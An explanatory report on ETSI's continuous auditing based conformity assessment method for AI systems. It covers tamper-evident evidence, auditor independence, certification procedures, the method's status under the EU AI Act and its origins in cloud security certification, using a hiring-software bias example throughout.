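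After checking the script and settings that make up the measurement set-up, the auditor also hashes and signs them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a fingerprint, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Each later delivery of evidence has to include the signature, which the auditor's system checks before it evaluates anything. If an engineer changes the script to ignore withdrawn applications, the fingerprint no longer matches. Harmless updates change the fingerprint too, so the auditor has to verify the set-up again after each one.

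A fingerprint alone doesn't prove which script ran, because a dishonest provider could send the approved signature while running a different one. Sealed execution prevents this. The measurement runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the machine's other software. The processor also signs a statement of which code it has loaded, called an attestation, which the auditor can check remotely.

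The certification body keeps a registry where customers can look up each certificate's scope, assessment frequencies and current status. If a monthly report never arrives, the registry shows a gap, so a provider could not hide a bad month by switching off the measurement. Customers could also check whether a certificate that a provider advertises has been revoked.

| Safeguard | Tampering it would reveal | What it would miss |
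|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the auditor | A false ratio or a lowered threshold | False counts |
| Fingerprint | A changed script or setting | A different script sent with the approved signature |
| Sealed execution | A different script | False input; mistakes in the approved script |
| Registry | A skipped report, a narrower scope, a revoked certificate still in use | Anything wrong inside a report |

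### What sealed execution costs and whom it trusts

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran three benchmarks on a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 inside a sealed environment in Amazon's cloud. The system publishes an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, test code and test data. It can also answer users' questions inside such an environment and attach proof that the answers came from the tested model, which would expose a provider that passed the audit with one model and sold another.

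The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the seal and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Testing 1,000 CVs of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $116, compared with $2.40 on a graphics processor, and take one machine almost 13 days. That is affordable for a quarterly test of hiring software but too slow for a check on the day a new model goes live. Schnabl and colleagues expect sealed graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price. Their prototype had to use a compressed model, so its scores do not exactly describe the full model.

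Sealing still requires trust in the code, the chipmaker and whoever physically hosts the machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to one chipmaker's technology, that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. Researchers have shown that someone with special equipment and access to the hardware can attack the memory connections in practice. They have also extracted the secret that first-generation chips use to make attestations, which makes it possible to forge them.

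This is awkward for one variant of the 2023 design, in which the auditor's and certifier's software runs in a sealed environment on the auditee's premises. Because the auditee hosts the hardware, the seal depends on the good conduct of the auditee, whom it is meant to control. Running the measurement in an outside data centre would mostly avoid this problem.

### Edited logs and badly chosen metrics

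All four safeguards can work correctly on false data. In the earlier month, the software shortlisted 60 of 400 women and the ratio was 0.75. If someone deletes 25 rejected women from the log before the script runs, the rate for women becomes 60 out of 375, or 16%, against 20% for men, and the ratio rises to 0.80. The approved script, running in a sealed environment, would then send the auditor a passing result on time.

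Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection:

- **Grade 0:** the AI system's own account of what it did.
- **Grade 1:** logs that the provider controls and can rewrite.
- **Grade 2:** records whose hashes an outside witness holds, so that later changes show.
- **Grade 3:** records that a sealed environment produced, so that the provider cannot invent them in the first place.

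They wrote the scale for AI agents and think a conventional audit is enough for a model that only scores applications for a human to decide on. But a provider can rewrite a hiring log just as easily as an agent's. A company that follows TS 104 008 fully might reach only grade 1, depending on how it checks integrity. It could reach grade 2 by sending the auditor a hash of each day's log every night, which is probably the cheapest useful addition to ETSI's method. If the company then deleted 25 applicants at the end of the month, its log would no longer match the hashes the auditor already holds. The CVs would never leave the company, and it would have only a day, instead of a month, to edit the log undetected.

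Genuine records can still mislead if they are incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification services that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its tool may have read only part of the content. In 74 of these, the tool had stopped at its limit of about 8 megabytes. A hash of such a reading is valid evidence only about the first 8 megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include whether the observation finished, which population it covers and what it leaves out. For the hiring software, this information would show whether the ratio includes people who withdrew or applied through an agency.

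None of this helps detect a badly chosen metric. If the company had chosen the difference in shortlisting rates, the same month's data would have passed, and hashes and seals would prove only that the approved script had calculated that difference. Finding a bad metric takes a person who knows the law and the system and has no reason to prefer a lenient metric.

ETSI gives no reason for leaving these safeguards out. It may have wanted to avoid tying a general specification to particular technologies, or to spare small providers the cost. It could have done both by stating only the goal, for example that the auditing party must be able to detect any change made to the evidence after it was collected.

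### When the provider marks its own work

The obvious objection to CABCA is that the auditee largely assesses itself. In 2023, Knoblauch and Großmann wrote that people trust a company's own declaration less than an outside audit because the company has a conflict of interest. They planned for three separate parties, but TS 104 008 allows a single company to fill every role.

Clause 6.3.3 requires the auditing party to "maintain independence and objectivity", even when that party is also the auditee. It is unclear what independence would mean in that case. ISO 19011, the auditing guideline, advises that internal auditors be independent of the function they audit, if practicable. TS 104 008 has no such provision, so the team that built the hiring software could also write the script, set the threshold and record the status.

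ETSI replies in clause 5.3.4 that independence comes from clearly defined roles, reliance on objective evidence, transparency and the option of an outside assessment. This argument has some merit, because the company has to write down why it chose 0.80, and anyone with access to the file can trace a result back to the law. A regulator could later show that the reason was poor, which is much harder when an auditor never wrote the reasoning down. EU law also allows many providers of high-risk systems to assess themselves, so it is often fair to compare CABCA with a weaker form of self-assessment, and it leaves a much better record than a yearly checklist.

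An audit trail is a deterrent only if someone with different interests is allowed to inspect it. In self-assessment, the review of each report can stay inside the company, and the people affected receive only public summaries. "Objective evidence" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The ratio of 0.75 is objective once the company has decided whom to count, but a conflict of interest does the most damage in that decision. These safeguards are therefore convincing only for providers that use outside assessment.

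Ghanem and Al-Bander rate the auditor's independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, an outside organisation that the auditee pays gets 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays gets 3. They then grade the whole audit by its weakest aspect. In their model, even an auditor appointed by a regulator detects no rewritten logs if the provider controls the only copy. This result follows from their assumptions rather than from an experiment, but the reasoning is sound, because a more independent auditor does not stop the provider from altering the evidence.

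Two modest rules would answer much of the objection. Whoever records the status should not belong to the team that built the system or chose its thresholds. An outsider should also review the metrics and thresholds once, before the first cycle, even if the company judges every later report itself. This review costs far less than a permanent outside auditor, and it covers the decisions that affect every later result.

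### What certification procedures already provide

Certification bodies have long dealt with products that change after approval. Most of their procedures for this are in ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012*, the standard covers evaluation, review, decision, surveillance, changes, suspension, withdrawal, complaints and appeals. It also covers a directory of certified products, which would serve part of the purpose of the 2023 registry. ETSI requires the certifier to be accredited but does not mention ISO/IEC 17065.

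Kuch and Kirmes, the accreditation specialists, conclude that AI needs no new standard at this level. Certifiers can already combine audits, inspections and laboratory tests, and monitor a system after certifying it. For complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict, they consider monitoring through embedded inspection crucial to certification. Continuous evidence would fit into that framework as more frequent surveillance.

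They find that AI lacks certification schemes, which are the detailed rules for a particular kind of certificate. ETSI's living certificate depends on decision logic "as codified in the certification scheme", but TS 104 008 does not supply a scheme, so someone would have to write one before the first living certificate could be issued.

Kuch and Kirmes distinguish the tests a provider uses during development from conformity assessment methods, which need to be standardized and validated so that different bodies get comparable results. Under CABCA, each provider designs its own measurements, so two hiring products could hold the same certificate even if one company counted shortlists and the other counted final hires. A certification scheme could fix this by prescribing the metrics, which would take the most important choice away from the provider.

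Automatic decisions fit less well with ISO/IEC 17065, which requires the certification body to assign at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review it, according to ANAB, an American accreditation body. ANAB adds that a review without full information is by definition impossible. A certifier could hardly meet this requirement by having an employee approve each renewal without seeing the evaluation. More scrutiny is likely if AI helps to produce the evidence, as with a model that guesses applicants' sex from their names. Quality Magazine reports that AI counts as critical if it affects any part of a conformity assessment, from selecting what to examine to surveillance.

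Automatic revocation would also cause sound systems to lose their certificates by chance. If a single failure ended the certificate, the sound system with 20 metrics from the earlier example would have about a 99% chance of losing it within a year under monthly assessment. Customers might have to stop using the software each time, and the provider could appeal only afterwards.

Wrong renewals are harder to notice than wrong withdrawals, because a provider will complain at once if it loses its certificate unfairly but has no reason to complain if a faulty check lets it keep one. A certifier that automates only one of the two decisions should therefore probably automate withdrawal.

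*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, offers a better compromise. Under its "live certification", a material change leads to a flag or a downgrade pending review. A ratio of 0.65 would immediately put the hiring software's certificate under review, so customers would be warned on 1 May. A person would then check the logs, the sample size and the cause before deciding whether to withdraw the certificate. This is nearly as fast as automatic revocation, and the provider can question the person who makes the final decision.

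The rules may soon change, as a public enquiry on a new edition of ISO/IEC 17065 closed on 12 October 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026). JSA (2026), the Japanese standards association, lists ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for designing AI assessment schemes, as still in development. It also sees a growing need to move from assessments centred on people to ones that presuppose digital systems. Until a scheme sets different rules, a certifier that wants to offer a living certificate would be wise to use software to flag problems and keep a person responsible for each renewal and withdrawal.

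## Legal standing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not mention CABCA or give legal status to a system that passes it. A provider that follows TS 104 008 gets organised evidence to use in the Act's own procedures, which it must still complete. How much the evidence helps there depends mostly on the kind of system and on which harmonised standards exist.

### Why it brings no presumption of conformity

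Under the AI Act, only a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal brings a presumption of conformity, and ETSI wrote TS 104 008 outside the European Commission's request for AI standards. The Commission addressed that request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and amended it in 2025, according to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

The Commission also could not have cited TS 104 008 as a harmonised standard because it is a technical specification. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, requires a harmonised standard to be a European Standard. ETSI could turn the text into a European Standard, but it would need a request from the Commission and would have to go through the longer approval procedure.

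Descriptions of the method tend to blur its legal standing. Fraunhofer FOKUS announced it under a title about auditing AI systems "in accordance with the EU AI Act", and ETSI writes in clause 10.2.1 of "alignment with legal obligations". "Aligned" is fair if it means that ETSI designed the method around the Act's articles, but the term has no legal effect and a buyer cannot take it to mean "compliant".

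TS 104 008 cites the wrong article of the AI Act in one place. Clause 10.1 lists the articles that CABCA supports and labels Article 17 as post-market monitoring, which is Article 72. The list also includes Article 17 a second time, correctly labelled as the quality management system. Clause 4.1 gives the right number for post-market monitoring. The mistake is understandable, because Article 17 requires the quality management system to include post-market monitoring, but a company that copied the list into its Conformity Specification would omit Article 72.

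The lack of a presumption matters when someone disputes the evidence. Suppose a regulator questions how the hiring company dealt with bias. If the company had applied a cited harmonised standard on bias, the regulator would have to presume that the software meets the requirements the standard covers. With CABCA alone, the company has to persuade the regulator that the shortlisting ratio was a suitable measure and 0.80 a suitable threshold. The Operationalization Specification helps by recording the company's reasons, but the regulator can reject them.

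A provider can still obtain the presumption of conformity by using CABCA to run the tests that a cited standard prescribes. The presumption comes from the standard, so the provider would also have it if its staff ran the tests by hand. But the provider must apply the standard as written. If it keeps its own metric because the standard's is awkward to automate, it loses the presumption for the requirement being tested.

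### The standards that CABCA is waiting for

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission, the request it is working on covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. A year later the standards were still in development. The Commission first cited one of them, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026.

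The numbers that CABCA needs would come instead from the standards for Article 10, on data and bias, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Those standards may contain fewer numbers than ETSI hopes, because it is hard to see how one standard could require the same accuracy for marking exams and for detecting tumours. They seem more likely to prescribe how to choose and justify a metric, which would leave much of operationalization to the provider.

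ETSI may be right that future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment, but the Commission's request gives this prediction only weak support. The request does not list Article 72, so no standard dedicated to post-market monitoring is due. The standards for Articles 17 and 43 could still include requirements for it.

If the standards are not delivered or are inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. In September 2025, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission whether it would consider using them to replace deficient standards.

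That question was part of an inquiry into how the AI standards are made. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, had complained that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes. The Commission had told the organisation that the department concerned held no documents showing these affiliations. The complaint relied on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

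The European Commission replied that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus, and that its own task is to monitor the process and review the result before citing it. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, then asked for a meeting before 16 June 2026 to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency.

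The European Ombudsman issued her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), on 25 November. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make these bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. A news item the Ombudsman published two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), presents this as a request. The Commission has no legal duty to follow it.

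The complaint is about deciding what to measure and how much of it is acceptable, a kind of decision that CABCA leaves to each provider. A threshold picked by the hiring company affects one product, and a regulator can dispute it. Who takes part in setting the threshold matters more when it is in a cited standard, because every provider that applies the standard gets the presumption of conformity.

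### The new dates

The late standards are a main reason why the high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its preamble also blames delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now begin on two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in the Act's listed uses, such as hiring, education and biometrics.
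- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Both dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. A company that starts CABCA now will have about a year to collect results before the first date, and it may have to change its metrics during that year if the Commission cites a standard on bias or accuracy.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without significant design changes.

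### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 sets different conformity assessment procedures for different groups of high-risk systems. A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments.

| System | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | No |
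| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the Act's requirements | If the product's law requires one |

Following TS 104 008 does not change which conformity assessment procedure applies to a system. This matters most for biometrics, where makers can use internal control only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Without these, the maker of a face-recognition system would need a notified body even if it ran CABCA every day.

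A similar rule applies to products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The Act keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. The Digital Omnibus removes machinery from this group and places it under the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

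The hiring software falls under internal control, which means that the company assesses itself. Annex VI requires it to verify three things.

First, the company's quality management system has to comply with Article 17. CABCA helps little here because it measures the AI system, although the company can include CABCA's assessment procedures in its quality system. EN 18286 is much more useful for this step.

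Second, the company has to examine the technical documentation and judge whether the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. CABCA helps most with this step because it supplies dated results, the reasons for each threshold and links to the relevant articles. The company still has to cover every requirement, including those for which it found no metric.

Third, the development process and the post-market monitoring have to match the documentation. CABCA's version control makes this easy to check for anything in the Operationalization Specification. For example, the company can see whether it ran the monthly bias test described in its documentation.

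The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity. A "conformant" status from an assessment cycle cannot replace it. Clause 9.4.2 of TS 104 008 lists what the company should tell stakeholders about a result, and most of that list matches Annex V, which sets the content of the declaration. Both include the system's identity, the provider's name and address, a statement of conformity and the standards used. ETSI's list leaves out the details of any notified body. It also leaves out the statement that the provider takes sole responsibility and the signature with the signatory's name and function, without which nobody has formally accepted responsibility for the claim.

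### What a notified body can demand

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. It has legal powers that TS 104 008 does not give an outside assessor. Where necessary, it can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data, including through an API. It can require more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its parameters.

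CABCA could speed up this work. The interface ETSI recommends could provide the data access, and two years of monthly results might persuade the notified body to ask for fewer extra tests. But the notified body has to decide for itself whether the system meets the Act, so it cannot rely on ETSI's automated route alone.

Under the amended Article 43, assessments of AI in regulated products are also subject to these powers and to the rules on assessing and periodically auditing the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already work under product laws can assess high-risk AI for now if they have shown that they meet certain requirements of the Act, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

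The hiring company could not use a notified body. Member states designate these bodies for particular types of system, using a list of codes in the new Annex XIV. Of the Act's listed uses, the codes cover only three, all biometric: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. The company can get a voluntary certificate through CABCA's certification path. This may impress customers, but it does not replace the company's own assessment under Annex VI.

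### Whether a pass spares a retrained system a new assessment

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Suppose the Act's duties already apply and the hiring company has completed its first assessment. In March it retrains the model. On stored applications, the new version's shortlisting ratio is 0.84, below the old model's 0.92 but above the threshold of 0.80, and the cycle reports a pass.

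Whether the company needs a new assessment depends first on whether it planned the change in writing before the original one. If it did, the change is not a substantial modification. Such plans go in the technical documentation, where Annex IV calls for a detailed description of predetermined changes to the system and its performance, and of the technical means that keep the system compliant.

Article 43 repeats the exception for planned changes, but only for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Recital 128 describes these systems as adapting automatically, so a model that engineers retrain and release may not qualify. This should not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes to any system.

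The company could have written that it would retrain the model every quarter on the previous two years of applications, without changing the inputs or the architecture. It could have added that it would release a new version only if the ratio on stored applications was at least 0.80 and the other metrics stayed within stated limits. CABCA would supply the metrics, the limits and a record showing that each retraining stayed within them. ETSI requires neither a description of the planned changes nor a test before release, so the company would have to provide both itself.

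If the company had no such plan, the next question is whether the retraining affected the software's compliance. The Act does not define "affected", which has two plausible readings.

On a narrow reading of the Act, a change affects compliance only if the system no longer meets a requirement. Passing the continuous audit is then good evidence that no new assessment is necessary, but only for the requirements the company measures and only to the extent that its thresholds are sound.

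On a broad reading, the change only has to be relevant to whether the system complies. Retraining is, almost by definition, because the new training data must be examined separately for bias under Article 10, and calculating a shortlisting ratio does not do this. The fall from 0.92 to 0.84 also suggests that the software now treats women less favourably, even though it still passes.

The broad reading has more support in the surrounding text, from both the lower threshold in Recital 128 and Annex VII. Annex VII requires a provider with a certificate to inform the notified body of any change that "could affect" it. The notified body then decides whether to demand a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. Neither passage settles what the definition means, but a careful company would not rely on the pass alone.

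| What happens in March | Ratio | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains as planned in its original documentation | 0.84 | No |
| The company retrains without a plan | 0.84 | Unclear; the pass is useful evidence but does not settle it |
| The company retrains as planned, misses its own limit and releases the model anyway | 0.75 | Probably, because the plan did not cover this result |
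| The company starts selling the software for choosing whom to dismiss | 0.84 | Yes, because the intended purpose has changed |

For a new assessment, the hiring company repeats the three checks in Annex VI. If it has a working CABCA set-up, it already has most of the evidence. CABCA probably helps most here by making a new assessment easy enough to do whenever there is doubt. The company makes the first decision on whether the change was substantial, though a regulator can later disagree.

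For a face-recognition system, a new assessment means paying a notified body and waiting for it, so the maker has more reason to want the audit pass to be enough. But the maker does not make that decision. Its best course is to agree the planned changes and their limits with the notified body at the first assessment.

Systems sold before the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppose the company has sold its software unchanged since 2026 and first retrains it in March 2028, three months after the duties begin. If the retraining is a significant change of design, all the high-risk duties apply from then on. Under Recital 177 of the Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the company has no approved plan to rely on, because it never carried out an initial conformity assessment. One sentence in the European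 Parliament and Council's preamble is stricter still, saying that the exemption lasts "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged".

A CABCA pass helps little here because it concerns the software's results, not its design. The rule also gives providers a reason not to change old models. A company that finds a ratio of 0.75 in an exempt system might hesitate to retrain it, because retraining could end the exemption. Equal-treatment law still applies to the software, so leaving it unchanged is also risky.

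### How long a certificate lasts

Article 44 limits the certificates that notified bodies issue under Annex VII to four years for systems in the uses listed in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. Each certificate states its own period within that limit. The notified body can extend a certificate, subject to the same limit, but only after a reassessment.

If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body's response must be proportionate, it must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal.

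These rules leave room for continuous evidence as a warning. A certificate can last four years, and if the model changes every quarter, monthly results would help the notified body notice problems between its periodic audits. The rules leave much less room for the automatic decisions of ETSI's living certificate. Software that revoked a certificate as soon as a ratio fell below 0.80 would do so without judging proportionality or giving the provider a chance to correct the fault, and automatic renewal would skip the reassessment.

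### Post-market monitoring

CABCA fits Article 72 better than any other part of the Act. A monthly measurement with a stored result and a link to the legal requirement is the kind of performance data that Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse.

The provider's logs don't contain all the necessary information. Article 72 also refers to data from deployers (the organisations that use the system) and, where relevant, to an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. For the hiring software, the company would need to ask employers whether recruiters follow the shortlist. It might also have to study what happens when applicants write their CVs with chatbots. CABCA can include such data if someone supplies them, but ETSI's list of evidence is almost entirely technical records.

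The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to set a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council removed that requirement, saying this would let providers fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must now publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template that is voluntary according to the preamble.

The change suits CABCA because a company can build its plan around the Operationalization Specification without copying everything into an official form. But the company loses some certainty, since a binding template would have shown exactly what a regulator expects. The guidance is due only three months before the duties for hiring software begin, so a company that waits for it will have little time to adjust its measurements.

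A failed measurement can have legal consequences that ETSI does not mention. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Missing its own threshold does not prove that the provider breached the Act, especially if the threshold was strict. But it gives the provider a reason to investigate at once, and a dated report makes it hard to deny later that the provider knew of the failure. The status "Non-conformant (temporary)" in ETSI's forecasting example does not suspend the Article 20 duty. The report also does not replace the notification that Article 73 requires after a serious incident.

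The law also limits what the company can share with an auditor. The new Article 4a lets it process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or disability, to test for bias only where strictly necessary. The company may not transmit the data to other parties or let them have access, and it has to delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. On an ordinary reading, it could send an outside auditor the shortlisting rate for each group but not the records behind it. The auditor could then not recalculate the result, which weakens the traceability that ETSI wants. The company could reduce the problem by letting the auditor check the script on invented applicants. (Sex is not in this protected category, so the shortlisting ratio for women and men raises the problem less sharply.)

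The machine-readable file may help rejected applicants. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. They can ask for the documentation in machine-readable form if they need it for their work, and the authority can request it from the provider. An equality body investigating a complaint could therefore see the monthly ratios, the threshold and the months in which the software failed, even though ETSI does not require the company to publish any of these.

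## Where the method came from and how far it has been tried

TS 104 008 adapts continuous auditing, an idea accountants have had for decades. Software checks a company's transactions as they happen or soon afterwards, so auditors don't have to wait until the end of the year and examine a sample. In 1991, Vasarhelyi and Halper described an early system of this kind at AT&T Bell Laboratories, for auditing large paperless databases. The method suits accounts because many of the rules are definite, such as the rule that a payment needs an approved invoice.

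### The cloud version

The direct ancestor of CABCA is a method for certifying cloud services. A bank that stores customer data with a cloud provider can't easily inspect the provider's systems, so it relies on certificates from outside auditors, which can go out of date just as an audit of an AI system can. Knoblauch, in *Continuous auditing certification*, a white paper from the EU-funded project EU-SEC, proposed three ways to keep the assurance current, from weakest to strongest:

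- **Continuous self-assessment:** the provider runs automated checks on its own.
- **Extended certification:** an outside auditor issues a conventional certificate, and the provider adds its own continuous checks.
- **Continuous certification:** an independent auditor controls both the conventional audit and the continuous checks.

The two stronger options both keep the conventional audit. TS 104 008 also has three paths, but none requires a conventional certificate.

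The white paper also split the repeated checks between programs, which would read logs and network statistics, and people, who would read documents, examine records and verify that procedures existed and worked. In TS 104 008, the corresponding phase (A2) consists of programmed measurements. The method therefore lost much of its provision for human checks when it moved to AI, even though requirements such as effective human oversight probably need them more than cloud security does.

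### The EU-SEC pilot

EU-SEC ran for three years and ended in December 2019. Its budget was about three million euros, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS. Jürgen Großmann of Fraunhofer FOKUS coordinated the project (Global Security Mag, *European Cloud Security Project Provides Tools for the Development of Cybersecurity*). The Spanish bank CaixaBank led the part on finance, according to Finextra.

Knoblauch and Großmann describe the trial of continuous certification. It covered two services through which banks and regulators exchange sensitive personal data. The first combined open-source cloud storage with a custom plug-in that encrypted messages and documents on the user's side. A second partner from the banking industry supplied the other service, which had a different architecture. The trial worked as follows:

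1. The partners selected the requirements that mattered to them from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls by the Cloud Security Alliance.
2. Each service made its evidence available through an Audit API, as in the 2023 design.
3. A tool called Clouditor collected the evidence and assessed whether the services met their objectives. For the first service, it also checked the underlying servers, storage and database in Amazon's cloud.
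4. The results went to a certifying body set up for the pilot, which issued a certificate after a successful evaluation.

Knoblauch and Großmann conclude that this confirmed the "technical applicability" of the approach. That is a fair description, because one tool gathered evidence from two differently built services and a certifier could act on the results.

The pilot didn't involve an AI system, and cloud security is much easier to audit automatically. *EMERALD* describes a metric for the version of the encryption protocol that a service uses. The possible values are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the recommended minimum is 1.2, and a program can check the setting every five minutes. The version isn't open to interpretation, whereas the result in the hiring example depended on which of three metrics the company chose.

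The pilot is also weak evidence that continuous auditing saves time or money. CORDIS's *The European Security Certification Framework*, the project's summary in the EU's research database, reports significant savings of time and resources in preparing for audits, but attributes them to EU-SEC's other pilot, in which certification schemes recognised each other's results. A manager at Nixu Certification, which sells certification and took part in the project, called continuous certification "a much more efficient and flexible way of conducting audits".

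The most serious gap is the lack of evidence about errors. Knoblauch and Großmann don't mention planting faults to see whether the checks would find them, or comparing the results with a conventional audit of the same services. The certificate shows that the services passed the checks, but an insecure service could also pass if the partners had chosen the wrong checks. CORDIS rates the framework's maturity at technology readiness level "7+" on a scale of nine, where level 7 means a working prototype in a realistic setting, but this rating doesn't measure whether the framework certifies the right services.

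### From cloud security to AI, and to ETSI

Fraunhofer FOKUS moved the method to machine learning in IML4E, a project that Großmann led from 2021 to 2024 with twelve partners in Germany, Finland and Hungary. In 2022 he and Knoblauch presented the idea to ETSI's committee on testing. Their slides, *Continuous Auditing Based Certification for ML-enabled Systems*, list five documents that ETSI could write. The only trial they cite is the one in cloud security.

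One of the five proposals was a report on measurable quality attributes and how to connect them to the Audit API. It might have supplied the shared list of metrics that TS 104 008 lacks. The researchers had already started such a list in *Towards Continuous Audit-based Certification for MLOps* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2022), with attributes for data, models and the development process. A year later they called it incomplete and decided to derive the requirements from each system's risks instead.

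TS 104 008 follows the risk-based approach. This approach can fit any system, which is useful because an image classifier and a sales forecaster need different tests, but each provider has to invent its own metrics. In a January 2026 flyer, ETSI lists the documents on testing, documentation and CABCA as the three achievements of its AI working group. The proposed report on the Audit API is not among them.

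The researchers also changed the method's name, from continuous audit-based "certification" to "conformity assessment", the term Knoblauch was using by November 2023. The new term is broader and suits a method that providers can also use on their own. By February 2024, ETSI was preparing the specification under its present number. That September, *Final MLOps methodology and the IML4E framework* (Großmann, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2024) described the method with many of the same elements as TS 104 008, including the modes of assessment, operationalization and updates to the conformity status.

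Großmann coordinated the project that first piloted the method, led the project that adapted it to AI and co-wrote the research on it. He also chairs the ETSI working group that wrote the specification. ITEA, the European research programme behind IML4E, lists preparing TS 104 008 among that project's results in its summary *Making MLOps easier for European enterprises*. Fraunhofer also has a commercial interest, as it offers paid consulting to organisations that want to adopt the method, according to ITEA's *Continuous certification for MLOps*.

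The documented trials all come from Fraunhofer or from projects it led. Inventors often help standardise their own methods because they know them best, but their involvement makes independent testing more important. ETSI also makes the evidence hard to find, because the eleven works that the specification lists as background reading include neither the EU-SEC pilot nor Knoblauch and Großmann's papers.

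### Trials on machine learning

The first step was a technical demonstration. By 2023, Knoblauch and Großmann had built components for Kubeflow and MLflow, two widely used open-source tools that run and record machine-learning pipelines. The components extract information from the records and send it to the Audit API.

Their example of incomplete customer records shows how the extraction could work. When the pipeline loads the data, it writes a warning to its log for each record with missing information. A program counts the warnings, subtracts them from the total number of records and sends the auditor both numbers, along with the raw log. This takes little extra work because the log already exists, but a record with a missing field counts as correct if the loading software issues no warning for it.

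Every type of record needs its own extractor, and some need a separate testing tool. These depend on the software that produced the record, so a company that changes its pipeline may have to rewrite part of its audit. Knoblauch and Großmann cite a review of 84 MLOps tools that found potential incompatibilities between them. They report "initial experimental results" from Kubeflow and MLflow but give no figures for accuracy, effort or running costs.

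They then planned a pilot with a real use case, image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure, but its results do not appear to have been published. ITEA reports gains at two companies in IML4E, but these were in machine learning generally, and the companies' projects concerned invoices and the energy consumption of buildings. For example, the invoicing company Basware raised the share of invoices that its software extracts with high accuracy from 60% to 74%. Continuous certification is not among the eight project results that ITEA lists as already in use. The work did produce a tool, which Großmann and colleagues list as "Pipeline Probe (former CABC-Mapper)".

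The closest thing to a test of CABCA on an AI system is a proof of concept on software that answers questions about medical images. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) applied the method to a model trained on ROCO, a collection of radiology images. It took the requirements from a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by the association of German notified bodies. The questionnaire is more demanding than the researchers' own list of metrics because assessors wrote it to assess actual products.

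The evaluation used the questionnaire only "partially", and its stated aim was to illustrate how an assessment could work. This proof of concept can show that some of an assessor's questions have measurable answers. Testing whether those answers are right would require having a notified body assess the same system and comparing the results.

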